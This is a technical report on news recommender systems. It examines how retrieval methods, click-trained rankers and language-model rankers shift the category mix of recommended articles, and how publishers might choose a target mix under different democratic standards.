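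The simplest reader vector is the average of the vectors of the articles that the reader has clicked. The trouble is that an average can't represent two separate interests. Suppose the first coordinate stands for football and the second for finance, so that a football article is $(1, 0)$ and a finance article is $(0, 1)$. A reader who has clicked eight football articles and two finance articles gets the vector

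$$u = \frac{8\,(1,0) + 2\,(0,1)}{10} = (0.8,\ 0.2)$$

The dot product of $u$ is 0.8 with every football article and 0.2 with every finance article. If the pool has 40 football articles and 20 finance articles, and the system retrieves 25, all 25 are about football. Finance was 20% of the reader's history, but none of the candidates are about finance, so no later stage can recommend a finance article.

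A balanced history causes a different problem, because articles that combine the two interests rank above articles about only one. With five clicks on each subject, the reader's vector is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and football and finance articles both score 0.5. An article about the takeover of a football club, at about $(0.71, 0.71)$, scores about 0.71 and comes first.

Real embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and the articles in a category are scattered, so the loss is rarely this complete. Even so, *kNN-Embed* (2022) describes nearest-neighbour search as often returning candidates from a single topic. The weighted sum in NRMS changes the balance between interests but is still a single vector.

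An older idea, from 2022, leaves the search alone and changes the training of the two towers. It adds a category loss, which penalises the model when the vectors of small categories are spread out differently from those of the largest one:

$$\ell = \sum_{i \geq 2} \left\lVert C_{1} - C_{i} \right\rVert_F^2$$

Here $C_1$ is the covariance matrix of the largest category's vectors, $C_i$ is that of category $i$, and the norm adds up the squared differences between their entries. This is meant to transfer what the model learns from a category with plenty of data to those with little. It may help the model represent small categories, but the formula does not set how many candidates they should get.

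### Searching with several vectors

The more direct remedy is to search more than once. *kNN-Embed* divides the items into clusters and gives the reader a separate vector in each, so the football and finance searches don't compete. The designer then has to set a quota of candidates for each search. In the example above, splitting 25 candidates in proportion to past clicks would give 20 football and 5 finance articles. An even split would raise finance to about half.

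*SetMIR* (2026) addresses two faults in systems that learn several vectors per reader. One is interest collapse, in which several vectors represent the same interest. The other is that the number of searches is fixed, so some use vectors that a particular reader doesn't need. During training, *SetMIR* matches each target item to a different vector, which pushes the vectors apart, and learns to score whether each interest is present. It then skips searches for inactive or redundant interests. On product advertisements at Snap, it beat four other multi-interest methods with 33% fewer searches per request, and raised the overall conversion rate by 3.1%. Whether it would preserve a reader's smaller interests in news is untested, and a day's news may contain very little on some of them.

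### Generating a topic code

In generative retrieval, a language model writes a code for the kind of article a reader might want, and the system looks for articles with that code. *Intent-Driven Semantic ID Generation for Grounded Conversational News Recommendation* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built for a chat assistant on a Chinese news platform where most articles expire within 24 hours.

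Every article in this system has a four-level code. The first level divides the news into 32 broad regions, the next two divide these more finely, and the last more or less identifies the individual article. The model generates only the first three levels, because the fourth would limit it to one day's articles. The system then retrieves current articles whose first two levels match the generated code exactly and whose third differs from it by no more than five.

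Strict matching gives a small, narrow set, with a mean of 5.2 candidates and a median of 3. Su and colleagues also tried looser matching, which produced larger sets that were less close to the predicted category. Allowing some difference at the second level raised the mean to 18.4 candidates but lowered the category overlap from 53.6% to 31.2%. Loosening the first level too gave 47.6 candidates and an overlap of 14.8%, which they describe as effectively random.

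The prediction is often wrong. The model's code pointed to the right editorial category in 20.0% of tests, compared with 10.3% for random choice and 16.8% for a baseline that used the reader's most frequent past topic. Strict matching can thus concentrate a list on a category the reader didn't want. There is little sign that the model favours the categories most common in training. It predicted the first level correctly 19.7% of the time for nine categories that were rare or absent in training, against an average of 23.5% over all 29. However, the correlation between training frequency and accuracy (0.35, $p = 0.055$) leaves some doubt.

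When no article matches, a fallback chooses the candidates and so determines their category mix. The paper is inconsistent about how often this happens. According to the main text, the fallback handles fewer than 5% of requests, but an appendix implies that it takes over whenever the first level is wrong, which is 87.6% of the time. The category shares of the retrieved sets would help show which figure is right, but Su and colleagues don't report them.

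### Why measurements are rare

Most studies don't report category shares at retrieval because they use MIND, a dataset that doesn't record which eligible articles were left out of a given list.

RecFlow, the short-video dataset from Kuaishou, is closer to what an auditor needs. It includes samples of the videos that the later stages discarded, and nearly 89% of the videos in it never reached a viewer. Each video has category labels at two levels, but Li and colleagues replaced the names with anonymous codes to protect privacy. A researcher could see a category shrink by half between two stages but not know whether it was sport or cookery. The samples also include only videos that retrieval had already selected, so they can't show which videos it left out.

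### Aspect-Aware Candidate Generation

Hardy and colleagues worked around the limits of MIND by treating all 6,997 articles in their test portion as available at once and building their own retrieval step. Their method, Aspect-Aware Candidate Generation (A2CG), is meant to let a publisher adjust the variety of candidates without retraining the model.

A2CG describes each article by five aspects: content, sentiment, category, political leaning and frame. A frame is the angle an article emphasises, such as economic consequences or morality. The content vector comes from the title and abstract, and the category labels come from MIND. Automatic classifiers supply the other labels, with reported F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.93 for sentiment, 0.76 for leaning and 0.68 for frames. A separate encoder for each of the four labelled aspects learns to place articles with the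 same label near one another.

Next, the method replaces each aspect's vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a fixed list of typical vectors learned from the data. Each article becomes a sequence of five code numbers, and a reader's history becomes a longer sequence with five code numbers per article. A small language model, trained from scratch on these sequences, predicts the five code numbers of the next article, much as a text model predicts the next words.

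The 25 most probable predictions become 25 search queries. A2CG turns each predicted code back into a vector, joins the five vectors end to end and retrieves the two closest articles, which gives 50 candidates per reader. (The paper also mentions a target of 25.)

To widen the search, A2CG reverses the sign of some aspects. If the query consists of aspect vectors $a_1, \dots, a_5$ and an article of $x_1, \dots, x_5$, their similarity is roughly $\sum_k a_k \cdot x_k$. Multiplying $a_3$ by $-1$ turns its term into $-a_3 \cdot x_3$, so articles score higher if they are unlike the prediction in that aspect and like it in the other four. If the model predicts an upbeat football story and the category is reversed, the search looks for upbeat stories far from football. A2CG reverses $n$ randomly chosen aspects with probability $r$, and otherwise reverses none.

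The table shows the results with $r$ at 100%. Here intra-list diversity compares the articles' feature vectors, the match with history compares categories (a higher score means a closer match), and fragmentation compares subcategories.

| Candidates | Intra-list diversity | Match with history | Fragmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of history | 0.417 | 0.510 | 0.698 |
| Random | 0.620 | 0.438 | 0.709 |
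| One article per cluster | 0.601 | 0.467 | 0.000 |
| MSN's own | 0.640 | 0.433 | 0.732 |
| A2CG, no reversal | 0.564 | 0.408 | 0.743 |
| A2CG, 1 aspect reversed | 0.634 | 0.425 | 0.723 |
| A2CG, 3 aspects reversed | 0.696 | 0.437 | 0.662 |
| A2CG, 4 aspects reversed | 0.668 | 0.423 | 0.621 |
| A2CG, all 5 reversed | 0.590 | 0.384 | 0.555 |

Searching with the average of a reader's history produced by far the least varied candidates, as the football example would suggest. It also matched the category mix of readers' histories best, so a single vector may serve readers with one dominant interest well. Plain A2CG's candidates were less varied than randomly chosen ones and matched histories less well. Its predictions evidently concentrated the candidates, often on the wrong categories.

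Reversing three aspects raised diversity to 0.696, the highest of any method, but reversing all five gave only 0.590. Hardy and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it follows from the geometry. There are ten ways to choose three aspects out of five, so a reader's 25 queries scatter in different directions. When all five are reversed, every query points the opposite way and the queries stay exactly as close to one another as before, so diversity returns to nearly the level of plain A2CG (0.564). Reversing all five only half the time gave 0.687, because the queries then covered two opposite regions.

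Lists also became more alike across readers as the number of reversed aspects grew, probably because readers' interests differ more than the opposites of those interests do. A fully reversed query points away from most of the news, and the closest articles on that side are probably the same few for many readers. Fragmentation fell to 0.555, compared with 0.709 for random lists, so these readers shared a narrower selection than chance would produce.

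The study's main shortcoming for an audit of categories is that it gives no category shares for the candidates, so higher diversity could come from differences in tone or framing with little change in topic. In one example, for a group of readers whose history was mostly non-political, reversing four aspects raised politically neutral articles about politics from 15% to 49% of the distribution. That is a large shift, but the researchers chose the group as an illustration.

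The study can't show whether readers would want these articles. Mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when clicked articles appear nearer the top, was 0.26 for MSN's own candidates and less than 0.02 for every version of A2CG. Hardy and colleagues rightly attribute this gap to the data, since readers could click only on what MSN had shown them. They also didn't run a ranker on the candidates, so they didn't measure whether the added variety survives ranking. A ranker that predicts clicks could move the familiar categories back to the top.

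## What ranking does to the category mix

A ranker sorts the candidates by score, and if a page has room for ten articles, the reader sees only the top ten. This cut-off can change category shares even when every score is correct. Scores also contain errors and biases from the clicks they are based on, which can favour some categories over others.

### Correct predictions can still shift the mix

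Suppose a reader clicks on any given sport story with probability 0.07 and on any given politics story with probability 0.03. If a site showed this reader equal numbers of both, 70% of the clicks would go to sport and 30% to politics. In that sense, 30% of the reader's interest is in politics. Now suppose the site has ten candidates of each kind for a list of ten places, and its ranker predicts both probabilities exactly. Every sport story scores higher than every politics story, so all ten places go to sport.

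If the goal is clicks, this is the right list. Ten sport stories bring an expected 0.70 clicks, whereas seven sport and three politics stories bring

$$7 \times 0.07 + 3 \times 0.03 = 0.58$$

The effect also occurs outside news. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018) showed that a person's main interests can crowd out their lesser ones in a recommendation list.

The outcome also depends on how many candidates each category has. With only four sport stories among the candidates, the same ranker would fill the other six places with politics, and sport would get a smaller share of the places than of the reader's interest. In practice, scores also vary within a category, so a big political story can rank above a routine match report. Sorting then favours the categories with the most high-scoring articles, even if their average score isn't the highest. Suppose ten crime stories all score 0.05,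 while five entertainment stories score 0.08 and another five score 0.02. The two categories have the same average, but entertainment stories fill the top five places.

Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of sorting from that of the scores in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*. They trained NRMS on Ekstra Bladet's data and turned its scores for 155 articles into probabilities. They then made two ten-article lists for each reader, one drawn at random according to those probabilities and one containing the ten articles with the highest probabilities. The KL divergence from the category mix of the editors' candidate lists averaged 2.06 for the drawn lists and 3.80 for the sorted ones. Both figures are partly due to the lists being short. About 12% of the articles appeared in no reader's sorted list, while every article appeared in at least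 one drawn list. They didn't report how many clicks a site would lose by drawing at random.

Neural rankers also produce lists that are more concentrated in a few categories than random lists are. Heitz and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every category is equally common and approaches 1 as a few categories make up most of the list. For lists of 20 on MIND, it was 0.76 for NRMS and 0.86 for LSTUR, compared with 0.66 for random lists. On Ekstra Bladet's data, it was 0.79 for NRMS and 0.83 for LSTUR, compared with 0.76 for random lists. Lists from a third ranker, NPA, were also more concentrated than random ones on both datasets.

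Whether a one-category list is best depends on the goal of the ranking. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) is based on the observation that people usually look through a list and use only the best few items. In its mathematical model, a varied list often maximises the value of those few items, while a one-category list is best if every item counts.

This argument for variety is weak for readers who rarely click. The reader above might want sport on 70% of visits and politics on 30%, and click on each story about the wanted subject with probability 0.1. The overall click probabilities are still 0.07 and 0.03. If the goal is for the reader to open at least one article, the best list has nine sport stories and one politics story. It succeeds on 45.9% of visits, compared with 45.6% for ten sport stories. If the reader instead clicked on half of the stories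 about the wanted subject, the best list would have six sport and four politics stories, and would succeed on 97% of visits, compared with 70% for sport alone.

### Biases in the scores

A ranker's predictions are inexact partly because it learns from clicks, which depend on where an article appeared as well as on the reader's interest. *DebiasedRec* (2021) reports that click-through rates fall rapidly with position on the page and rise with the size of the display. Suppose readers would open 5% of the stories they notice in both sport and politics. If the site puts sport at the top, where 90% of visitors notice it, and politics further down, where 30% do, the click-through rates are 4.5% and 1.5%. A ranker trained on these clicks will score sport three times as high as politics, and the error can persist if the site keeps retraining it on clicks from the resulting lists.

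In the mobile news app that Park audited, 65.4% of clicks came through headline modules and similar parts of the app. The largest category in the recommendation lists made up 37% of recommended items, while the largest category among clicks made up 69% of clicks. Readers' tastes and the prominence of headlines could both explain the difference, and the logs don't show how much each contributed. A ranker trained on all of the app's clicks would learn the effects of both.

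*DebiasedRec* tries to separate the two by splitting the predicted click score into a preference score and a bias score:

$$s_c = s_p + s_b$$

The model estimates $s_b$ from an article's position and size, and $s_p$ from its match with the reader. The site then ranks by $s_p$ alone. This works only if the data contain enough variation. If sport is always at the top and politics always lower down, no model can separate the effect of position from readers' interest in sport. Wu and colleagues conclude in their survey that such methods usually can't fully remove the bias without some knowledge of what unbiased data would look like.

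EB-NeRD avoids part of the problem because it logs only articles that came into view, so an article the reader never scrolled to doesn't count as rejected. Kruse and colleagues also shuffled the articles in each impression to remove positional bias. The shuffle keeps a model from learning from the order in the log, but readers had already clicked, so articles the site displayed prominently may still have extra clicks.

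Popularity features are another cause, because they give an article the same advantage for every reader, including those who never read its category. In Aftenposten's formula, popularity can add up to 40 points to an article's score and personal relevance up to 20, so a very popular football story can rank above an unpopular politics story even for someone who prefers politics. The mix also depends on how popularity is measured. In Kruse and colleagues' competition, the five most-clicked articles in the test pool included two on sport and one on news, while the five with the most reading time included three on news and none on sport. These are only two lists of five, but they show that a site could change its category mix by replacing clicks with reading time.

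A recency term in the score favours the categories that have published most recently, much as an age limit does in retrieval. Popularity measures also depend on age, because total clicks accumulate over time and favour older articles, while clicks in the past hour favour new ones. Several leading teams in the competition built features for timeliness, but the published results don't show how these affected category shares.

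Finally, rankers have much more data on some categories than on others. Entertainment makes up 23% of the articles in EB-NeRD and opinion only 3%. With few examples, a model may score every opinion piece near the overall average, which is rarely enough to reach the top ten. It may also overfit those examples and wrongly rank opinion pieces at the top, so the effect of sparse data on a small category is hard to predict.

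### The same 250 articles for 200,000 readers

The clearest evidence on ranking comes from the 2024 competition on Ekstra Bladet's data, in which every team ranked the same 250 articles for the same 200,000 readers. Picking articles at random reproduces the pool's category mix, so any large departure from that mix comes from the ranker.

The table shows percentage shares of the top five places for some of the models that Kruse and colleagues analysed. AUC measures accuracy on a separate set of logged impressions. CatBoost and LightGBM combine many small decision trees. The Transformer, HUIM and DIN are neural networks. DIN's designers built it to recommend advertisements.

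| Ranker | AUC | News | Sport | Entertainment | Crime | Auto-generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.0 | 16.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 | 9.6 | 38.0 |
| Transformer (winning team) | 88.6 | 13.0 | 31.0 | 16.6 | 13.0 | 0.7 |
| LightGBM (winning team) | 88.2 | 40.3 | 26.1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| CatBoost (winning team) | 88.1 | 45.7 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 17.8 | 0.0 |
| CatBoost, query-level loss (runner-up) | 87.9 | 9.1 | 2.0 | 30.1 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
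| CatBoost, pairwise loss (runner-up) | 87.5 | 15.2 | 1.4 | 8.5 | 1.5 | 36.6 |
| HUIM (runner-up) | 87.3 | 0.6 | 31.9 | 16.3 | 1.9 | 33.0 |
| DIN | 71.5 | 22.6 | 38.0 | 12.7 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| NRMS | 61.0 | 10.2 | 26.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 | 44.6 |
| Average of top 32 submissions | over 60 | 16.8 | 25.2 | 15.9 | 9.2 | 14.0 |

The news category had a stage ratio of 2.9 in the winning team's CatBoost model, 0.64 in NRMS and 0.04 in HUIM. Across the top 32 submissions, sport made up 16.8% of the pool and an average of 25.2% of the lists, a stage ratio of 1.5.

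Much of that rise came from the drop in auto-generated articles, from 38% of the pool to 14% of these lists. With those articles excluded, sport rose only from 27% of the pool to 29% of the top 32's lists. News, which had seemed to hold steady, fell from 26% to 20%, and entertainment rose from 14% to 18%. NRMS, however, strongly favoured sport, which made up 48% of its lists on the same basis. NRMS had also enlarged sport's share on MSN News.

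The share of auto-generated articles ranged from zero to nearly half. These articles are also an example of uneven training data. Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues note that they occur mainly in this special pool, so the models had seen few of them in training and scored them mostly by extrapolation.

Models with similar accuracy can recommend very different mixes of categories. The six most accurate models in the table are within 1.4 AUC points of one another, but the share of news in their lists ranges from 0.6% to 45.7% and the share of sport from 1.4% to 31.9%. The runner-up's two CatBoost models differ in their training loss, and auto-generated articles make up 1.9% of one model's lists and 36.6% of the other's. The winning team's final entry combined its three models. Compared with the Transformer alone, this raised AUC by only 0.6 points, but it raised the share of news from 13.0% to 41.6%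 and halved the share of sport.

Such differences are possible because AUC compares only articles from the same impression. EB-NeRD has on average about ten unclicked articles for each click, and editors or the site's own system had already selected all of them. Two models can order these short lists almost equally well and still put different articles at the top when ranking 250 new ones.

The figures for individual models are less certain than the overall spread. Kruse and colleagues ran each method only once, so some of the differences may come from chance in training. The teams also used different features and data preparation, so no difference can be attributed to the type of model. The fixed list of 250 articles represents one moment in the news, whereas a live site adds and removes articles all day.

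Some features in the dataset also contained information from the future, such as how popular an article would become. The organisers allowed teams to use them because a ban would have been hard to enforce. When the winning team removed these features, the AUC of its Transformer fell from 88.6 to 77.0. The category shares may therefore differ from those the same models would produce on a live site, where future popularity is unknown.

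### Differences between men and women

Of the 200,000 readers, 28,404 identified themselves as men and 5,030 as women. The table shows each category's share of women's lists minus its share of men's lists, in percentage points.

| Ranker | Sport | Entertainment | Crime | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Transformer | −14.5 | +11.3 | +7.1 | −0.6 |
| DIN | −14.3 | +7.0 | +2.0 | −0.8 |
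| LightGBM (winning team) | −13.4 | +4.1 | +3.7 | +5.0 |
| NRMS | −10.2 | +1.7 | −0.2 | +2.7 |
| CatBoost (winning team) | −6.5 | +2.0 | +1.3 | +4.4 |
| HUIM | +1.2 | +0.4 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Average of top 32 submissions | −6.3 | +2.6 | +1.9 | +0.9 |

This report uses 14.5 points for the Transformer's sport gap, the figure in the paper's table. The paper's text gives 11.3, which was probably copied by mistake from the table's entertainment figure.

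Most of the rankers gave women less sport and more entertainment than men. The sport gap averaged 6.3 points in the top 32 submissions, 4.7 in the top 48 and 3.1 across the best submissions of all 78 teams. The average falls partly because a weak ranker's lists resemble random ones, which have no gap. But high accuracy doesn't require a large gap, since HUIM was almost as accurate as the Transformer and gave women slightly more sport than men.

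Competitors could use gender as an input, so some models may have relied on it directly. NRMS as originally designed builds a reader's vector from clicks alone, so its 10-point gap presumably reflects what men and women had read before. Removing gender from the inputs therefore might not remove the gap. The results don't show whether women wanted less sport than men, or by how much.

### Rankers that use language models

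The competition's models date from 2024. Researchers have since tested language models for ranking in several ways, but few have measured the effect on category shares.

The smallest change to an existing ranker is to replace the part that reads the headlines with a pre-trained language model such as BERT. *A Survey on LLM-based News Recommender Systems* (2025) reports experiments with this change on four rankers, using a small version of MIND. It measures category diversity as the entropy of the categories in the top five articles, scaled so that 100 is a perfectly even mix. Diversity rose from 37 to 44 for NRMS and from 35 to 40 for TANR, but fell from 30 to 25 for LSTUR and from 33 to 26 for NAML.

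The increases are weak evidence that language models add variety, because all four modified rankers did little better than chance, with AUCs between 50% and 53%. A near-random ranking gives a varied list for the same reason that a random draw does. The survey suggests that the dataset was too small to train the modified rankers properly. MANNeR, the most accurate model in the experiments with an AUC of 68%, also uses a language model, and its category diversity of 34 was in the middle of the range for older rankers.

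A more radical design has no candidate list, and a language model instead writes the headline of the article that the reader is likely to open next. Ishihara (2026), in *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, trained a version of Llama 3 on about 20 million browsing sessions from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei. For each of 193,815 headlines, the model generated the next one, and Ishihara compared it with the headline that readers had most often opened next. The readers' choices included 101,026 different headlines, but the model's output included only 20,689. The generated headlines were also more similar to one another in meaning.

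Ishihara attributes part of this narrowing to memorisation. A headline that many people opened appears many times in the training text, and the model tends to memorise it and repeat it after unrelated articles. A slightly garbled version of one popular headline, about the brain reacting before a person makes a choice, made up 13% of all the output. The model produced it after articles about travel during China's Spring Festival and job cuts at Twitter. The correlations supporting this explanation are moderate, about 0.3 between a headline's frequency in the logs and how closely the model reproduced it.

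The comparison probably overstates the narrowing that a live system would cause, because the model always chose the most probable continuation, which has much the same effect as taking the top ten instead of drawing at random. When Ishihara trained a second model on sessions with no repeated target headlines, the number of different headlines in the output nearly doubled. But the output became more similar in meaning, and exact predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. The second training set was also about a hundred times smaller, so we can't attribute the change to removing repeats alone. Ishihara doesn't report category shares, so we don't know which topics gained.

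Language models can also rank articles or posts from a written instruction, without training on a site's clicks. The social network X began using its language model, Grok, to rank feeds in 2025. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) asked three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to pick 10 posts out of 100 from X, Bluesky or Reddit. They gave the models only the posts' text. All three models picked a higher share of posts about news and social concerns than the pool contained, and a lower share about daily life.

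A follow-up, *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026), used 10,000 posts from X by 1,000 survey respondents. When LLMs selected posts under a neutral instruction, the share of news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among the selected posts than among the rest. Because this topic made up 49% of posts by people aged 65 and over but only 15% of posts by people aged 18 to 24, the models also selected older authors more often, without being given their ages.

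The wording of the instruction changed how strongly the models preferred certain topics. Topic accounted for 11.4% of the variation in which posts the models selected when the instruction asked for controversial posts, but only 1.0% when it asked for popular ones. Adding like and repost counts shifted the selection towards posts that already had attention, raising the average number of likes on selected posts from 2.8 to 7.8, but topic remained the strongest predictor.

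These results suggest that a language model choosing from text alone may increase the share of news, whereas many of the click-trained rankers on Ekstra Bladet's data reduced it. The comparison is loose because the experiments used social media posts instead of news articles, the selections weren't personalised, and a post about "news and social concerns" may be an angry comment rather than reporting.

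## Deciding what the category mix should be

In the 2024 competition on Ekstra Bladet's data, the leading teams' lists contained more sport on average than the pool did. That is too much if lists should match what the newspaper publishes, but far too little for a reader who opens almost only sport articles. A publisher that wants to correct its category mix therefore needs to give its re-ranker a target distribution of categories. The target could follow the reader's history, match the mix that editors publish, give every category an equal share, set a minimum share for hard news, or reflect what readers say they want.

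### Possible standards

A target based on a reader's history keeps room for their smaller interests, which sorting by predicted clicks can crowd out. The publisher already has the data, and the reader's choices determine the target.

But the history depends partly on what the site showed, and a category that the reader never opened gets no places. A history also records attention, whatever the reason for it. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) describes someone who reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep recommending articles about the illness. The choice of period matters too. In the MSN data that Vrijenhoek studied, readers' histories contained more hard news than their clicks on the day studied.

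The mix that editors publish reflects their judgement of the news, and it gives every reader the same target. But it counts articles regardless of their importance, so a routine match report or an auto-generated article counts as much as a long investigation. At an aggregator, the supply depends on which publishers take part and how much each produces. A newspaper could avoid some of these problems by basing the target on the part of the front page that editors fill by hand.

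Giving every category an equal share can favour some subjects over others, because the result depends on how the categories are defined. Each of MSN's 14 main categories would get about 7%. Hard news would fall from 36% of the catalogue to 14% of the recommendation lists, because only two of the categories count as hard news. Movies, music, TV and entertainment would rise from a combined 4% to 29%. If MSN had split "news" into politics, US news and world news, the target would be different for the same articles.

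A minimum share of hard news changes only the lists that fall below it and otherwise leaves the mix to the reader. But the publisher has to choose the minimum, and no theory of journalism specifies one. Faults in the category labels also affect the rule. On MSN, for example, an exposé about a hospital wouldn't count towards the minimum if it was filed under health.

Finally, a publisher can ask readers what they want, although people's answers about news are unreliable. Gambaro, Larcinese and colleagues (2023), in *The Revealed Demand for Hard vs. Soft News*, compared an Italian survey from 2008 with data from television meters in about 5,000 homes in 2009 and 2010. In the survey, 80% of people said they watched TV news every day, but according to the meters, fewer than 3% did. The same doubt applies to a Pew Research Center survey (2025), in which 62% of Americans said they often get news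 about government and politics, and 19% said so of entertainment. That survey also asked what people get, which may differ from what they want. An exaggerated answer can still be a reasonable target, since someone may want to read more politics than they do.

### Four models of democracy

In *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, Helberger (2019) argues that the right standard depends on the role the media should play in a democracy. Helberger describes four models, each leading to a different kind of recommender.

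In the liberal model, citizens decide for themselves what they need to know. They should have enough information to vote, but beyond that they have the right to prefer celebrity news and cat videos. The recommender should follow their preferences without nudging them, and let them change its settings.

Under the participatory model, the common good comes first and citizens should take an active part in politics. A recommender should therefore highlight what people ought to know, and might nudge a reader who mostly reads sport towards some political news. Non-political articles still belong in the list, because they help people reflect on everyday problems.

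In the deliberative model, citizens form their opinions by encountering opposing arguments, so the recommender should give different views equal space. It can use a reader's profile to find views that are new to that reader. The critical model prioritises marginalised voices and articles that provoke or challenge.

In *RADio*, Vrijenhoek and colleagues translated the models into expected scores on their metrics. The table restates the two that matter most here.

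| Model | Match with the reader's history by topic | Overlap between readers' lists |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Close | Low |
| Participatory | Loose | High |
| Deliberative | No expectation | High |
| Critical | No expectation | No expectation |

The liberal and participatory models conflict directly. Let $d$ be the fraction of places that would have to change category to turn one mix into another. If two readers have histories $h_1$ and $h_2$ and receive lists $l_1$ and $l_2$, then

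$$d(l_1, l_2) \geq d(h_1, h_2) - d(h_1, l_1) - d(h_2, l_2)$$

Suppose one reader's history is 70% sport and 30% politics, and another's is 20% sport and 80% politics, a difference of 50 percentage points in sport. If each reader's list stays within 10 points of their history, the two lists must still differ by at least 30 points, so no algorithm can match both histories this closely and also give both readers the same category mix.

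A page has more than one list, though. Helberger suggests that the front page could carry a varied selection that everyone sees, while the recommender offers further reading. NU.nl and Aftenposten already use this kind of layout. Publishers that do so should decide whether their target covers the whole page or only the personalised part. If editors fill the top places with politics, a list of softer news underneath may be acceptable even under the participatory model.

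The deliberative and critical models are mostly about viewpoints and voices, so a category target alone can't satisfy them. A list with five politics articles would fail both if all five quoted only government ministers.

Helberger concludes that there is no gold standard. The same measured result, a close match with a reader's history, is a success under the liberal model and a failure under the participatory one.

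### The dispute over soft news

People who argue for a minimum of hard news worry that soft news crowds out public affairs. In a list of fixed length it almost has to, but political scientists have argued for more than twenty years about whether this harms readers' knowledge of politics.

Baum (2002), in *Sex, Lies, and War*, argued that soft news helps because many people who ignore politics hear about foreign crises from programmes they watch for entertainment. Prior, in *Any Good News in Soft News?*, used an early 2002 survey of 2,358 US residents to test whether such viewers learn anything, and found very limited evidence that they do. Only about 5% of respondents named a talk show or "infotainment" programme as their favourite kind of news.

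Baum (2003), in *Soft News and Political Knowledge*, replied that long-term memory for facts is too narrow a test. People can form an opinion from a programme and forget the details, and Baum found signs that soft news influenced the attitudes of inattentive viewers. Prior later argued that as the choice of media grows, people who prefer non-political content can more easily avoid the news, so they come across politics by chance less often.

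Danish research gives some support to both sides. For *An Entrance for the Uninterested*, Andersen (2019) surveyed 2,680 voters twice around the 2015 election. People with little interest in politics were more likely to increase their use of soft news during the campaign, and those who did went on to look for more information about the election. Andersen considers this a likely step toward attending events or contacting politicians. *How News Type Matters*, based on a four-wave Danish panel, found that soft TV news reduced participation indirectly, through its effects on people's knowledge and confidence in their own political abilities, but also increased it directly.

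Most of this evidence concerns television programmes that present politics in an entertaining way. A news site's soft categories are largely football reports, recipes and film reviews, which rarely mention politics, so Baum's argument applies only partly to news recommenders. Some soft articles contain politics, though. In *What Do You Learn About Hard News from Soft News Outlets*, Yan, Milita and colleagues (2025) conclude from a study of *People* magazine's website that readers who avoid hard news may still come across it there. A publisher could promote such articles but would need more than category labels to find them.

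Soft articles might also keep people on a site long enough to notice the hard ones, but an experiment described in Penn State's *‘News finds me’ mindset may lead readers away from political, science news* gives a reason for doubt. Participants browsed a mock news site with ten hard stories and three soft ones. Those who believed that important news would reach them without effort were more likely to choose sport and entertainment.

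Gambaro and colleagues matched the Italian meter data with the content of each minute of the evening news and found that viewers were more likely to switch away during soft stories than during hard ones. Viewers were least likely to leave during sensational stories about crime, accidents and disasters. Both sides of the dispute tend to assume the opposite, that audiences prefer soft news. The difference between hard and soft news was smaller within a single channel's programme, where it showed mainly in the last 10 to 15 minutes. These viewers had already chosen to watch the news, so people scrolling through a feed may behave differently. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a minimum of hard news will drive a publisher's audience away.

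### Who decides

At most publishers, editors have the final say. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC and Der Spiegel. Twelve described business rules, which filter or reorder recommendations, as a crucial part of their systems. One organisation removes political programmes from rows labelled "if you liked" to avoid promoting a political persuasion. That rule lowers the share of politics for reasons unrelated to readers' interests.

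Another organisation dropped personalisation after six months because it wanted to treat all readers alike, as a printed newspaper does. It lets readers filter articles by interest instead. An interviewee elsewhere had the impression that every news site had tried giving readers full control and abandoned it because editors then found it harder to push stories they considered important.

Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity of What?*, interviewed 12 staff members at three Dutch public organisations: a news organisation, a broadcaster and a library. Eleven mentioned balancing categories or topics. At the news organisation, journalists' selection comes before expected clicks, and editors can switch the recommenders off at any time. The organisation is developing a personalised recommender to show readers important news they have missed, an aim close to the participatory model.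 The broadcaster wants to widen its viewers' horizons, but its staff insist that viewers decide what they watch.

These goals are principles, so someone still has to turn them into a target percentage for each category. If nobody does, the engineers who choose the ranker's training objective and features will set the mix without meaning to.

Some public broadcasters use scores to decide the category mix. Meese and Herbertson (2025) report in *Civic Ground Truth in News Recommenders* that journalists at Swedish Radio label stories that serve its public-service goals. The Dutch broadcaster NPO asks thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and its recommender uses the answers as a weight. Meese and Herbertson propose asking a nationally representative sample of Australians to rate articles for both personal and public interest. The sample would include people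 who hadn't chosen to read the articles, and the two ratings would separate what people enjoy from what they think society needs. They had no results when they published the plan.

### Topic controls and the Digital Services Act

Social media platforms have recently given users more say over the topics they see. Trattner describes the controls available by November 2026. Facebook users can describe their interests in their own words, a change Meta announced on 13 October. Meta combines these descriptions with its existing signals. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" has topic controls for the feed, short videos and Explore page. TikTok offers "Manage Topics" and keyword filters, but says its topic controls don't remove a subject entirely.

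Trattner argues that a reader's explicit request should outlast later clicks. Reading one related article, for example, shouldn't cancel a pause on a topic. In a target distribution, a request to see less of a topic would lower the category's share, a month's pause would set it to zero for that month, and an exclusion would keep it at zero until further notice. Many people never open the settings, so the publisher still needs a good default.

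Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act, as Trattner summarises it, requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering content, it must give users direct access to that choice. Article 38, which applies only to designated very large platforms and search engines, requires each of their recommenders to have at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling.

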